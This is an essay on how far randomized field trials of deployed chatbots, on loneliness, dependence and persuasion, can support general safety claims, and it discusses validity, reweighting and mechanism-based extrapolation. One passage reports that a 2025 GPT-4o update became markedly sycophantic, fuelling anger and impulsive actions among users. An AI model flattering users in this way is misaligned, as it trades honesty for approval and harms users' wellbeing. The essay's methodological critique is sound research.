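# Can Randomized Field Trials of Deployed AI Systems Support General Safety Claims?

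## What a randomized trial shows and what a safety claim says

In a randomized field trial, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions of use and measure outcomes in their ordinary setting. Researchers now run these trials on AI systems that the public already uses, mostly chatbots, to learn whether the systems persuade people, make them lonely or dependent, or spread false beliefs. Companies and governments often want the results to support something broader, a general safety claim. This is a claim that a system, used by given people at a given scale over a given period, raises a named harm by no more than a stated amount relative to a stated alternative.

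If a trial finds no average harm from a chatbot, can its maker call it safe? In a trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people were randomly assigned to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A company could truthfully advertise all of these results. Yet in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely than users who gave them up for one day. To understand how both results can be correct, we need to consider carefully what a trial measures.

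### What random assignment measures

Each person in a trial has two potential outcomes: how lonely she would be after three weeks with the chatbot, and after three weeks without it. The difference between them is the chatbot's effect on her. Nobody can observe this effect, because she cannot both use the chatbot and go without it during the same three weeks. Here are invented scores for six people, on a scale where 10 is loneliest.

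| Person | With the chatbot | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Cora | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Eli | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Fay | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

The bottom right cell holds the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference the treatment makes to the outcome across the people studied. It is zero, although half of these people end up lonelier.

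Researchers see only one of the two scores for each person. If chance assigns Ana, Dev and Fay to the chatbot, they average 5.67, the other three average 5.67 without it, and the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. If chance instead assigns Dev, Eli and Fay to the chatbot, the averages are 7 and 5.67, and the chatbot appears to add 1.33 points of loneliness. There are 20 ways to split six people into two groups of three, and the errors cancel out over all 20. Randomization therefore gives an estimate that is right on average over repeated draws, and a way to calculate how far off a single estimate is likely to be. It does not ensure that the two groups are alike in any one trial. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2018) criticizes the belief that it does, and quotes a World Bank manual that makes this mistake.

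Larger samples shrink the error, but even a large trial identifies the mean of the individual effects and not how those effects vary from person to person. A careful analyst of the six might notice that scores varied more among chatbot users, but that would not show whom the chatbot had hurt.

Participants also don't always follow their assignment. Suppose Fay tries the chatbot once and drops it, so her score stays at 6. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers still count her in the chatbot group because they compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to. Excluding her would undo the randomization, since people who quit tend to differ from people who stay. Averaged over all six people, offering the chatbot now lowers loneliness by a third of a point, though actual use would still have no effect on average. The offer looks mildly beneficial because Fay, one of the people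 the chatbot would hurt most, stopped using it. The effect of the offer is the right number for a company deciding whether to put a product on sale, but a poor guide for an employer or school that plans to make everyone use it. Deaton and Cartwright warn about this gap between people who decline a treatment in a trial and those who would later have to accept it.

The economist John List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, gives four conditions under which the difference between the groups is an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect. First, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, and everyone treated must get the same version of the treatment. Second, chance alone must decide who is assigned to the treatment. Third, people must follow their assignment. Fourth, researchers must measure everyone at the end, or lose people only for reasons unrelated to the treatment.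 Together these conditions make up internal validity, the degree to which a trial correctly identifies the effect among its own participants. Randomization secures only the second, which is why Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, call it necessary but not sufficient.

The study by Zhao and colleagues may not fully meet the last condition. During the two weeks of abstinence, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean). In a survey two weeks later, the gap was 0.16. But 76 percent of the long-abstinence group (233 of 306) answered that survey, compared with 66 percent of the controls (209 of 319). If people who found abstinence pointless or unpleasant were less likely to reply, differences in who replied could explain some of the apparent lasting benefit.

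### Surveys, assigned use and ordinary use

Where researchers randomize affects what they measure. *Field experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) proposed six factors that determine how far an experiment counts as a field experiment, including the subject pool, the stakes and the environment. List now uses three: who takes part, in what setting, and whether they know they are being studied. A laboratory experiment puts convenient volunteers, often students, in an artificial setting, and they know they are being studied. An artefactual field experiment keeps the artificial setting but recruits the people the question concerns. A framed field experiment gives those people real tasks and stakes, though they still know about the study. In a natural field experiment, they go about their daily business without knowing about the study.

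Most trials of AI harm do not use that last design. Many are survey experiments, randomized studies within a questionnaire that pay respondents to attend to the AI system. Others assign use by asking participants to chat with a product every day for some weeks, or to give it up. The companion trial does this, as does the study by Zhao and colleagues, a deactivation experiment, which removes a technology from existing users for a time. A field trial of a product in ordinary use would instead vary the product itself among people who came to it for their own reasons.

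List writes the gap between a laboratory estimate and the effect in the market under study as a sum:

τ(lab) − τ° = ΔS + ΔE + ΔA + ΔP

Here τ(lab) is the average effect in the laboratory and τ° is the average effect among the right people in their natural setting with nobody watching. The four terms on the right are the errors from the wrong population, the artificial environment, participants' awareness, and only some people agreeing to take part. A framed field experiment removes the first two errors and keeps the others. The deactivation experiment is close to a framed field experiment. Its participants were existing ChatGPT users in their daily lives, but each had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, use Chrome as a main browser, and accept $40 a week to stop using AI. The sample therefore leaves out anyone unwilling to give up AI for two weeks for that money, probably including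 people badly dependent on a chatbot. Participants also knew what they had given up. The researchers had the control group abstain for one day, partly to reduce this problem by making both groups feel they were in an abstinence study.

Few harm trials use the natural design, for two reasons. Chat logs don't reliably show whether someone is lonely, so researchers have to ask, which means recruiting people, informing them and usually paying them. Also, only the product's maker can give half the users a different version without telling them.

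Makers routinely run randomized trials on deployed systems, known in the industry as A/B tests, and the best-known failure among them suggests that realistic conditions are not enough to establish safety. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company began to withdraw the update three days after its release. According to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model slightly off, but favourable user ratings in A/B tests persuaded the company to launch. Those ratings came from real users in ordinary use, but they measured approval, which flattery tends to raise.

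### A proof with a narrow scope

Even a flawless trial has a limit that better design cannot remove. Cartwright (2007), in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?*, separates methods that clinch a conclusion from methods that merely vouch for it, and she puts the ideal randomized controlled trial (RCT) among the clinchers. She considers subgroups of participants who are alike in every cause of the harm except the treatment. In an ideal trial, these subgroups occur in the same proportions in the treated and untreated groups. If the harm is more frequent among the treated, it must therefore be more frequent with treatment than without it in at least one subgroup. Only the treatment can explain the difference within that subgroup, so the treatment causes the harm in at least some participants. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept that conclusion.

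The proof establishes its conclusion only for the people who enrolled, not for the target population, the people the safety claim is about. Even to conclude that the treatment harms somebody in the target population, one must assume that this population contains one of the affected subgroups and that causes work the same way within it. The trial establishes neither assumption. A deductive conclusion can be no more probable than its weakest premise, so one doubtful premise makes the conclusion doubtful even if nine others are almost certain. Deaton and Cartwright reach a similar position on statistical grounds, writing that if an estimate happens to lie close to the truth, it is the truth "in the trial sample only".

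External validity is the degree to which a trial's effect holds for other people, settings, treatments, outcomes or times. It remains in question even for natural field experiments. In List's example, a retailer has measured an effect on customers in Atlanta in 2026, but a policymaker needs to know what the effect would be in Phoenix in 2030.

### The seven parts of a safety claim

A general safety claim has the form "system S, used by people P at scale K for period T, raises harm H by at most d relative to alternative C." The claim can go beyond the evidence on any of these variables. The table compares the two loneliness trials with this form.

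| Part | Companion trial | Deactivation experiment | Premise that neither trial supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, system | One AI companion | AI assistants as people normally use them, chiefly ChatGPT | Other products and later versions have similar effects |
| P, people | 183 participants | 625 US-based users willing to stop for pay | Other users respond alike on average |
| K, scale | Under 200 people | 625 people | The effect per person stays the same when millions use the system |
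| T, period | 21 days | 14 days, with a survey two weeks later | Harm does not build up over months or years |
| H, harm | Loneliness, social health, relationships | Loneliness, well-being, social contact | These measures track the harm of real concern |
| d, size | No overall effect | About 0.10 standard deviations more loneliness with AI | An increase of up to d is tolerable |
| C, alternative | Daily word games | Two weeks without AI assistants | People would otherwise do this |

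The maker of the companion may truthfully assert the second column. The word "safe", with no qualification, asserts most of the fourth as well.

Some of those premises may be true, and evidence from outside a trial can support them. Others already look doubtful. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of abstaining was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, though it did not vary with how much time they spent on AI each day. Length of use is therefore a likely effect modifier, a feature of people or settings that changes the size or sign of an effect, and the average effect could differ in a population that had held accounts for more or less time. No experiment can establish the premise about d, because someone has to decide how much extra loneliness is acceptable.

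Researchers have begun to write standards that would keep these gaps visible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines and a template for reporting a finding. The template has slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its margin of error, the outcome, the comparison and the study period, and it ends by stating that anything beyond the study's scope needs more evidence. This covers most of the schema, but the template has no separate slot for scale, and it reports an estimate rather than the ceiling that a safety claim asserts. The guidelines also require a p-value below 0.005 for new causal claims, which means that if there were no effect, a result at least that far from zero would turn up in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. The main loneliness result of Zhao and colleagues has a p-value of 0.028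 and would count as suggestive. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and the paper presents them as a starting point for a standard.

Human uplift studies measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task, including dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a project led from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that developers and governments increasingly use such studies in decisions about deployment. But the practitioners they interviewed described challenges to internal, external and construct validity (how well a study's treatments and measures match what they are meant to represent).

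### Why harm is easier to show than safety

One example is enough to show that a system harms someone, but showing that it harms nobody requires ruling out every possible example, including those no one has looked at. Deaton and Cartwright list refutation among the uses of a trial that need no extrapolation, since a single result can be a counterexample to a general proposition or prove that a treatment can have an effect. If the deactivation result is sound, the general statement "everyday use of AI assistants does not make people lonelier" is false, even if it is true of many users.

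The companion trial cannot show that the chatbot harmed no one. In Cartwright's analysis, equal outcomes in the two groups of an ideal trial show only that if the treatment causes harm in some participants, it prevents harm in others, as happens with the six invented people above. The companion trial's results also hint at uneven effects. Participants who wanted social connection treated the chatbot as more human, and those who treated it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This pattern was absent among the word-game players.

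This asymmetry is easy to overstate. A trial has to be sound to show harm, and participants in the deactivation experiment rated their own loneliness knowing which group they were in, which may have affected their ratings. A safety claim with all seven parts filled in is also only about the average effect over P, not the effect on every person everywhere. If researchers drew participants at random from P, the average effect in the sample would be an unbiased estimate of the average in P. A large trial of that kind could support a modest claim about the same product over the same few weeks, but no single trial can establish the open-ended claim.

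A trial must be precise enough to either refute or support a safety claim. It refutes a claim that harm rises by at most d only if its whole confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) lies above d, and supports the claim only if the whole interval lies below d. Suppose d is 0.05 standard deviations of loneliness. Assuming a two-sided test, the deactivation experiment's p-value implies an interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. If the companion trial split its 183 participants evenly and compared their scores once, its margin of error would be roughly 0.29 on either side of the estimate, or about 0.17 if the analysts adjusted for earlier scores that correlated at 0.8 with the later ones. So neither trial can show whether the increase is above or below 0.05, even among its own participants. The companion trial's result was null, meaning the effect could not be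 distinguished from zero, but with such a wide margin of error the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

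## Carrying a result to other people and places

Suppose a much larger companion trial had put the average effect on loneliness very close to zero. The app's maker would still need a reason to think the same is true of its customers, nearly all of whom never enrolled. Deaton and Cartwright argue that every inference from a trial's participants to other people needs its own justification, most of which has to come from outside the trial. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out rules for deriving such inferences from stated assumptions. Defenders of trials reply that a trustworthy answer about some people is a good starting point.

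### Support factors

A cause usually produces its effect only when certain other conditions are present, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. In one of their examples, a television left on burns down a house only if there is also a wiring fault, something flammable nearby, and so on. A chatbot might likewise deepen loneliness only in people who have few friends and many free evenings. The average effect in a population would then depend on how common such people are. Two populations will have the same average effect only if their support factors have the same combined influence on it.

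Estimates of how much payments to parents who keep their children in school raise attendance vary widely. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates from a range of countries, which run from −8 to +38 percentage points. All but four are positive, as expected. They say the payments usually work because parents want the money and do not much object to schooling, schools are close and adequately staffed, and the agency involved cares about the families. The fact that those conditions hold in many countries is a much stronger reason to expect success in the next one than a count of past successes. Bertrand Russell's chicken expected food every morning because the farmer had always brought it, until he wrung her neck at Christmas. Deaton and Cartwright add that a randomized trial would have led to the same conclusion as the chicken's.

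Deaton and Cartwright dislike the yes-or-no question of whether a trial "has external validity". A trial can be useful even if its result does not hold elsewhere, because researchers often learn a great deal by working out why the result changed. Answering yes can also mislead. The RAND health insurance experiment of the 1970s and 1980s estimated how much patients cut their medical spending when their share of the bill rose. Policy analysts have since treated the figure as a universal constant, although later studies have reportedly failed to reproduce it. In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), Deaton and Cartwright add that, unless researchers drew a representative sample, whether a result holds elsewhere depends on "material facts about the world" and is not a property of the study. If they are right, a company cannot find out whether its customers resemble the participants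 by running the same trial more carefully.

### The reweighting formula

Pearl and Bareinboim agree that applying a trial's result elsewhere requires something from outside the trial, but they complain that the literature mostly lists "threats", or things that might go wrong. They want "licensing assumptions", conditions under which the transfer is valid. They suspect that researchers prefer to list threats because doing so looks prudent, while stating an assumption explicitly attracts criticism.

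Their simplest case is a trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population, here New York. The left side is the probability of outcome y there if everyone received treatment x. The expression do(x) means that somebody assigns the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than letting people choose it. On the right, z is an age group. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome among people of that age who received the treatment in the Los Angeles trial. P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are that age, which a census can supply without any experiment. The symbol Σ<sub>z</sub> means adding up the product of these two numbers over all age groups. The effect in New York is the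 result for the treatment minus the result for the alternative.

The same arithmetic works directly on average effects. In this invented example, an app slightly reduces loneliness in less isolated users and increases it in isolated ones. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Users | Effect on loneliness | Share of trial | Share of app's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less isolated | −0.05 | 80% | 30% |
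| Isolated | +0.20 | 20% | 70% |
| Average effect | | 0.00 | +0.125 |

In the trial, where 20 percent of users were isolated, the average effect is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0. Among the customers, 70 percent of whom are isolated, it is 0.3 × (−0.05) + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.125. The trial has no error in it, and the app affects each kind of person in the same way in both populations, but the maker would be wrong to assume that the average effect on its customers is also zero. If the largest tolerable increase were 0.05, the app would pass only in populations where no more than 40 percent of users were isolated.

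The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the trial had 1,000 participants, with half of each group assigned to the app. The margin of error on the trial's own average would be about 0.12. Only 200 participants are isolated, but they get 70 percent of the weight in the corrected estimate, so its margin of error would be about 0.20. The corrected estimate of 0.125 would then be compatible with no effect.

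*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) gives the formal conditions for such a correction. Researchers must measure every effect modifier that differs between the participants and the target population, so that among people with the same modifiers, the treatment's effect does not depend on whether they enrolled. Each of these groups in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the trial. Participants and the target population must also receive the same treatment, and one person's enrolment must not affect another's outcome.

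Measuring every modifier is harder than it looks because a measured characteristic may only be a proxy for the one that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that nobody recorded age in Los Angeles or New York, only language skill, which rises with age but doesn't affect the outcome. If the cities' language scores differ only because New Yorkers learn languages younger, the cities have the same age distribution and the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. Both explanations could produce the same scores, so researchers couldn't tell from the data alone whether to correct the result.

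Weighting by account age, the likely effect modifier in the deactivation experiment, could be an example of this mistake in AI trials. Account age might change the effect directly, because habits take time to form, or it might be a proxy for the personality of early adopters. Weighting by it would be right in the first case but could be badly wrong in the second. The simple formula doesn't work for minutes of daily use, because it requires characteristics that the treatment doesn't affect, and using a chatbot changes daily use.

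If a group is missing from the trial, the trial provides no estimate of P(y | do(x), z) for that group, and reweighting cannot supply one. Deaton and Cartwright point out that a trial may also lack variation in its setting. Someone who ran an experiment during low inflation may have no way to adjust its result for high inflation. Similarly, a loneliness trial in one country gives no estimate of how the effect depends on anything uniform across that country, such as how it pays for mental health care.

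Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used this kind of correction in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They wanted to compare chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage with a human campaign advertisement, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. So they borrowed an estimate from an earlier study, in which the advertisement had shifted opinion by 0.097, or 9.7 percentage points. Both studies recruited through Prolific, an online panel of paid respondents, but the two samples differed slightly but detectably on ten characteristics recorded beforehand. After Chen and colleagues weighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, the estimate fell to 0.059. The chatbots shifted opinion by 0.136 on average, which was more than the advertisement under either estimate, but the correction roughly doubled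 their lead.

A drop of two-fifths is surprisingly large for samples that looked so similar. If the change in mix caused all of it, the advertisement's effect must have depended heavily on some of the ten characteristics. The standard error, which measures imprecision, also halved, from 0.016 to 0.008. Changing the mix usually makes an estimate less precise, as in the invented example, so the new estimator may have done more than change the mix. The correction also carried the result only from one group of paid respondents to another, a much shorter step than carrying it to the electorate.

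### Where the assumptions come from

Deaton and Cartwright doubt that reweighting answers their objection. Randomization is attractive because it requires so little prior knowledge. If chance decides who gets the chatbot, researchers can estimate its effect on loneliness without knowing what else causes loneliness. But to apply the result elsewhere, they must know which of those other causes alter the effect, and this is the kind of knowledge randomization was meant to make unnecessary.

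Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that the new position is better than the old one. Researchers may have no idea why some people choose a treatment and others don't, but they recruited the trial's participants, so they know more about how those people came to be in it and can better defend assumptions about that. Pearl also appeals to a proof in Bareinboim and Pearl (2013). *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* gives a procedure that starts from a causal diagram, on which researchers mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. The procedure either produces a formula for transferring the result or shows that the diagram does not permit one. If the diagram does not permit one, switching to another statistical method won't help, and researchers have to add an assumption.

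Deaton and Cartwright recommend this work, with caveats. They argue that knowing some of the differences between two populations is not enough, because researchers who leave a mechanism unmarked on the diagram are assuming that it is the same in both. A company that marks only isolation assumes that nothing else about its customers alters the app's effect. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from that assumption but provides no evidence for the assumption itself. If the company could check the assumption only by measuring the effect among its customers, it would no longer need the trial. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

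In practice the two positions are largely compatible. Deaton and Cartwright are right that the formal method does not supply its own premises, but a company using it has to write them down. A critic can then object to a particular omission instead of to extrapolation in general.

In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, the economist Guido Imbens (2009) defended trials against an earlier version of Deaton's criticism, arguing that a credible estimate for some people is more useful than an unreliable estimate for everyone. He imagines Californian officials considering smaller class sizes. They have an experiment from Tennessee and non-experimental studies from Israel and Connecticut, none of which answers their question. Imbens would take all three into account, giving more weight to recent studies, to studies of pupils like California's and to designs that isolate the cause well. He would run any further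 experiment somewhere unlike Tennessee, to learn more about how much the effect varies. With enough different sites, researchers could estimate how the effect depends on local conditions and predict it for California.

This is sensible advice for AI trials, most of which test one product on one kind of participant. But someone must still decide which pupils count as "like California's". When other commentators suggested that informed readers could judge similarity from a good description of the sample, Deaton and Cartwright asked what kind of similarity they meant, since choosing the relevant features requires the same causal knowledge that is in dispute. It is also not obvious that credibility among the participants should come first. Degtiar and Rose cite work showing that an unrepresentative trial can be further from the truth about a target population than a study with no randomization.

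Imbens concedes that only volunteers take part in experiments, and that regulators have approved treatments and later reversed the decision after harm appeared in groups that the original trials had underrepresented. He expects a vaccine that works in the United States to work against the same strain in Africa, because the biology is stable, but he would not expect an English school reform to transfer directly to American schools. Loneliness and dependence work through habits and relationships, so findings about them probably transfer more like the school reform than the vaccine.

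Little of the defence of randomized trials, then, is about whether their results apply elsewhere. Imbens (2018), in *Comments On: Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, calls himself "more sanguine" than Deaton and Cartwright, mainly because trials have made empirical economics more credible. The statistician Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, calls some of their criticisms of randomization invalid but likes their discussion of generalizing much more. Deaton and Cartwright also criticize J-PAL, a research network that promotes trials of anti-poverty programmes, for comparing results across countries too readily. Yet in a training lecture, *The Generalizability Puzzle*, even J-PAL recommends combining trials with theory and descriptive evidence rather than applying trial results directly to other places.

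### How far effects have travelled

How much this matters depends on how much effects really vary. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2019) compared 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, 474 of them randomized. For the typical pairing of programme and outcome, someone who used the existing results to predict whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect would be right 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Predictions of the effect's size would typically be off by more than twice the average effect. Chance differences between samples accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in results. Vivalt (2020) is a later journal version with the same title. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, gives the success rate in that version as 61 percent.

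Vivalt could predict the sign of the effect in other settings at least 90 percent of the time for bed nets against malaria, cash payments for school enrolment, and text-message reminders for attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, the predictions were barely better than chance. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics and charities. Taking such study characteristics into account reduced the unexplained variation, "modestly" according to Vivalt's 2019 slides and "appreciably" according to the 2020 article. Deaton and Cartwright mention parallel trials in Kenya that also found a smaller effect when the government, rather than a charity, delivered the same programme. Similarly, an AI trial in which researchers watch for distress and remind people to log in may find different effects from those of the ordinary product.

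Some programmes have also worked in very different places. Deaton and Cartwright describe trials in six countries of a programme that gave extremely poor people livestock, training and other support. In every country except Honduras, where the programme's chickens died, the effects were largely positive, lasting and similar in size.

Repeating a trial at many sites can still mislead about other sites if the sites are not chosen at random. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied 111 randomized trials of a programme that sent people reports on their energy use. The trials covered 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even though Allcott had detailed data on the households. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded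 more strongly. Utilities had also started with heavy users, who had more to save. Trials of AI systems could be biased in the same way, in either direction, if companies that let outsiders study their products differ from those that refuse.

The most encouraging evidence for AI researchers comes from survey experiments. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, compared 27 studies with replications on different samples to find out why cheap online samples often give the same results as nationally representative ones. Degtiar and Rose explain that an unrepresentative sample biases the average effect only if effects vary between people and that variation is related to who takes part. Coppock and colleagues found that effects mostly did not vary much between demographic groups, so differences in who took part had little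 influence on the results.

That supports generalizing from trials of AI persuasion, which usually share the same design, in which people read or discuss an argument and then report an opinion. It is hard to reconcile with the advertisement estimate of Chen and colleagues, which should hardly have changed if the effect was much the same for everyone. It is weaker support for generalizing from trials of companionship, because an opinion measured minutes after a message is a different sort of outcome from loneliness over three weeks, and both loneliness trials found signs that responses varied.

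### Who joins AI trials

People who join AI trials have usually agreed to be studied, often for money. Chen and colleagues recruited 19,145 Prolific respondents for two surveys about American policy. Researchers commonly work in English and enrol only adults, and they usually exclude people in crisis for ethical reasons. These limits on who takes part would not matter if the chatbot affected everyone alike, and how much they matter depends on the harm in question.

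Being on a paid panel is, in principle, the easiest of these differences to handle. Panel members may be more or less isolated than a product's ordinary users, and a researcher can find out by asking both groups the same questions before the trial begins. The product's maker is well placed to survey its users, and could publish how many are isolated without revealing anyone's conversations. Researchers can also recruit with the target population in mind. In the invented example, enrolling 700 isolated people and 300 others, instead of 200 and 800, would bring the margin of error for the app's customers back down from 0.20 to about 0.12 without adding participants. Few trials could do this for every modifier that might matter, so someone has to choose the likely ones in advance.

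Results are harder to extend to other languages. A trial conducted only in English includes no one who uses the chatbot in Hindi, and the chatbot may also behave differently in Hindi, which would change the treatment as well as the people. A sample of English-speaking adults can support a claim about English-speaking adults, if the other assumptions hold. To extend the claim to everyone, a company would need either trials in other languages or a good argument that language makes no difference.

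Weighting can't correct for leaving minors and people in crisis out of a trial, because there are no results from them to weight. Suppose they make up 5 percent of an app's users and the app raises their loneliness by one standard deviation. This would raise average loneliness across all users by about 0.05 standard deviations, but the trial's estimate would not change. A company that excludes these users from its trials should either limit its claim to the users it studied or find other evidence about the excluded groups, particularly since they may suffer some of the gravest harms.

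## Extrapolating through mechanisms, with persuasion as the test

Reweighting works only if researchers know which features of people alter the effect. One way to find out is to identify the mechanism, the chain of causes through which a treatment produces its effect. If chatbots change political opinions by telling people things they did not know, they should change opinions wherever people lack the information and are willing to read it, and change few where everyone already knows it. Researchers who knew this would not have to guess whether age, income or language matters, because each would matter only through what people know and read.

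Deaton and Cartwright reason this way when they explain why payments for school attendance succeed in so many countries. The difficulty is showing that the same mechanism operates in the new place.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel addressed this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Under a policy Steel calls simple induction, researchers assume that a causal relationship carries over unless they know of a reason it would not. Trott points out in a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, that people who know very little about two populations would, perversely, have the most licence to extrapolate, because they know of few differences between them.

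They might instead insist on evidence that the mechanism is the same, but this runs into the extrapolator's circle, in which the evidence needed to extrapolate from a trial makes the trial unnecessary. If researchers showed that a chatbot informs a company's customers and that the information changes their opinions, they would no longer need the trial. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) mentions a milder version, in which the trial is almost redundant because even a very different result would hardly have changed the prediction.

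Steel's way out, comparative process tracing, requires researchers to learn only part of the chain in the target population. They first trace the whole mechanism in a population they can study freely. Then they work out at which stages the target is likely to differ in a way that would change the conclusion, and compare the two populations only there. Late stages are the most informative. Khosrowi illustrates this with a chain in which C is the suspected cause and Y the outcome:

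C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose the two populations are most likely to differ at Z and E, and C can influence Y only through E, which makes E a bottleneck. If changing C still produces the expected change in E in the target population, then no difference at Z, or anywhere else before E, has blocked the effect, so researchers don't need to check X, A, Z or B.

### Rats, mice and people

Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons that come from moulds on spoiled food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but experiments found no such effect in mice. People who had eaten aflatoxins had more liver cancer than other people, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease. A randomized trial on humans would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or like mice.

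The body processes aflatoxin in two phases. The first phase was similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison extremely well, but rats and humans did not. In rats, the toxic product attached itself to the DNA of liver cells, and one particular mutation was unusually common in those cells. Researchers found the same mutation in laboratory cultures of other cells, including human ones. They also found it in cancer-promoting genes of rats given aflatoxin, but not in those of untreated rats. People resembled rats at the stages where the species were most likely to differ, so the rat result was a better guide to aflatoxin's effect on people than the mouse result.

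The method supports a conclusion about whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, but is much less useful for estimating how often it does. Trott describes an attempt to estimate the size of the effect. Human cells had more aflatoxin attached to their DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit for the effect in humans. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the difference could be due to the setting. This limitation matters here because a general safety claim includes an amount of harm, d. Showing that a mechanism is present in the target population can refute the claim that a system does no harm there, but cannot by itself show that the harm is below d.

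Khosrowi also notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle. His doubt is understandable, because to conclude anything about cancer in people from a comparison at stage E, we have to believe that E leads to cancer in people, and that last link is also part of the target population's mechanism.

### Effects that nobody has seen yet

Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable. People had already eaten aflatoxin and some already had liver cancer, so the task was to attribute an effect to one of its possible causes, which Khosrowi calls attributive extrapolation. Policymakers usually need predictive extrapolation, in which neither the intervention nor its effect has yet occurred in the target population.

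A programme that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets reduces malaria only if people hang the nets over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in a district has ever received a net, researchers can't learn from its records what people there would do with nets or how much protection the nets would give. They could find out with a pilot scheme, but only by measuring the effect in the target population, which brings back the circle. They can still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask residents what they would do with a free net. Khosrowi thinks economists should use more of this qualitative evidence, while accepting that people may misjudge or misreport their own future behaviour, and that their answers won't give the size of the effect.

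Khosrowi separates three ways in which populations can differ, and a simple equation shows why reweighting deals with only one of them:

effect of the treatment = β + γW

W is an effect modifier, such as how much people already know. β is the effect when W is zero, and γ is how much each unit of W changes that effect. Reweighting replaces the trial's values of W with those of the target population, but keeps the trial's γ. In Khosrowi's example, extra tuition might make schooling more effective in one country and less effective in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need it. γ would be positive in the first country and negative in the second, so correcting for the amount of tuition with the other country's γ would move the prediction in the wrong direction. The target population may also lack a link in the mechanism.

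Even an accurate account of the target can go out of date, because an intervention sometimes changes the mechanism it relies on. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, which at first benefited both landowners and labourers. But two crops required faster harvesting, so landowners began renting combine harvesters, and labourers lost wages. Since landowners no longer needed to secure workers for the next season, they also stopped offering the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancies that had served this purpose. Someone who understood the village perfectly before the project could have predicted the initial benefits without foreseeing the labourers' later losses.

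A forecast about a new AI model is predictive in Khosrowi's sense, but it has one advantage over the bed net case because the early steps of the mechanism happen inside the product. A company can give an unreleased model any instruction and read what it writes. Whether this is enough depends on how well the text predicts the effect on the reader, which researchers have studied most closely in political persuasion.

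### Facts as the route to persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they moved opinion by 9.4 points.

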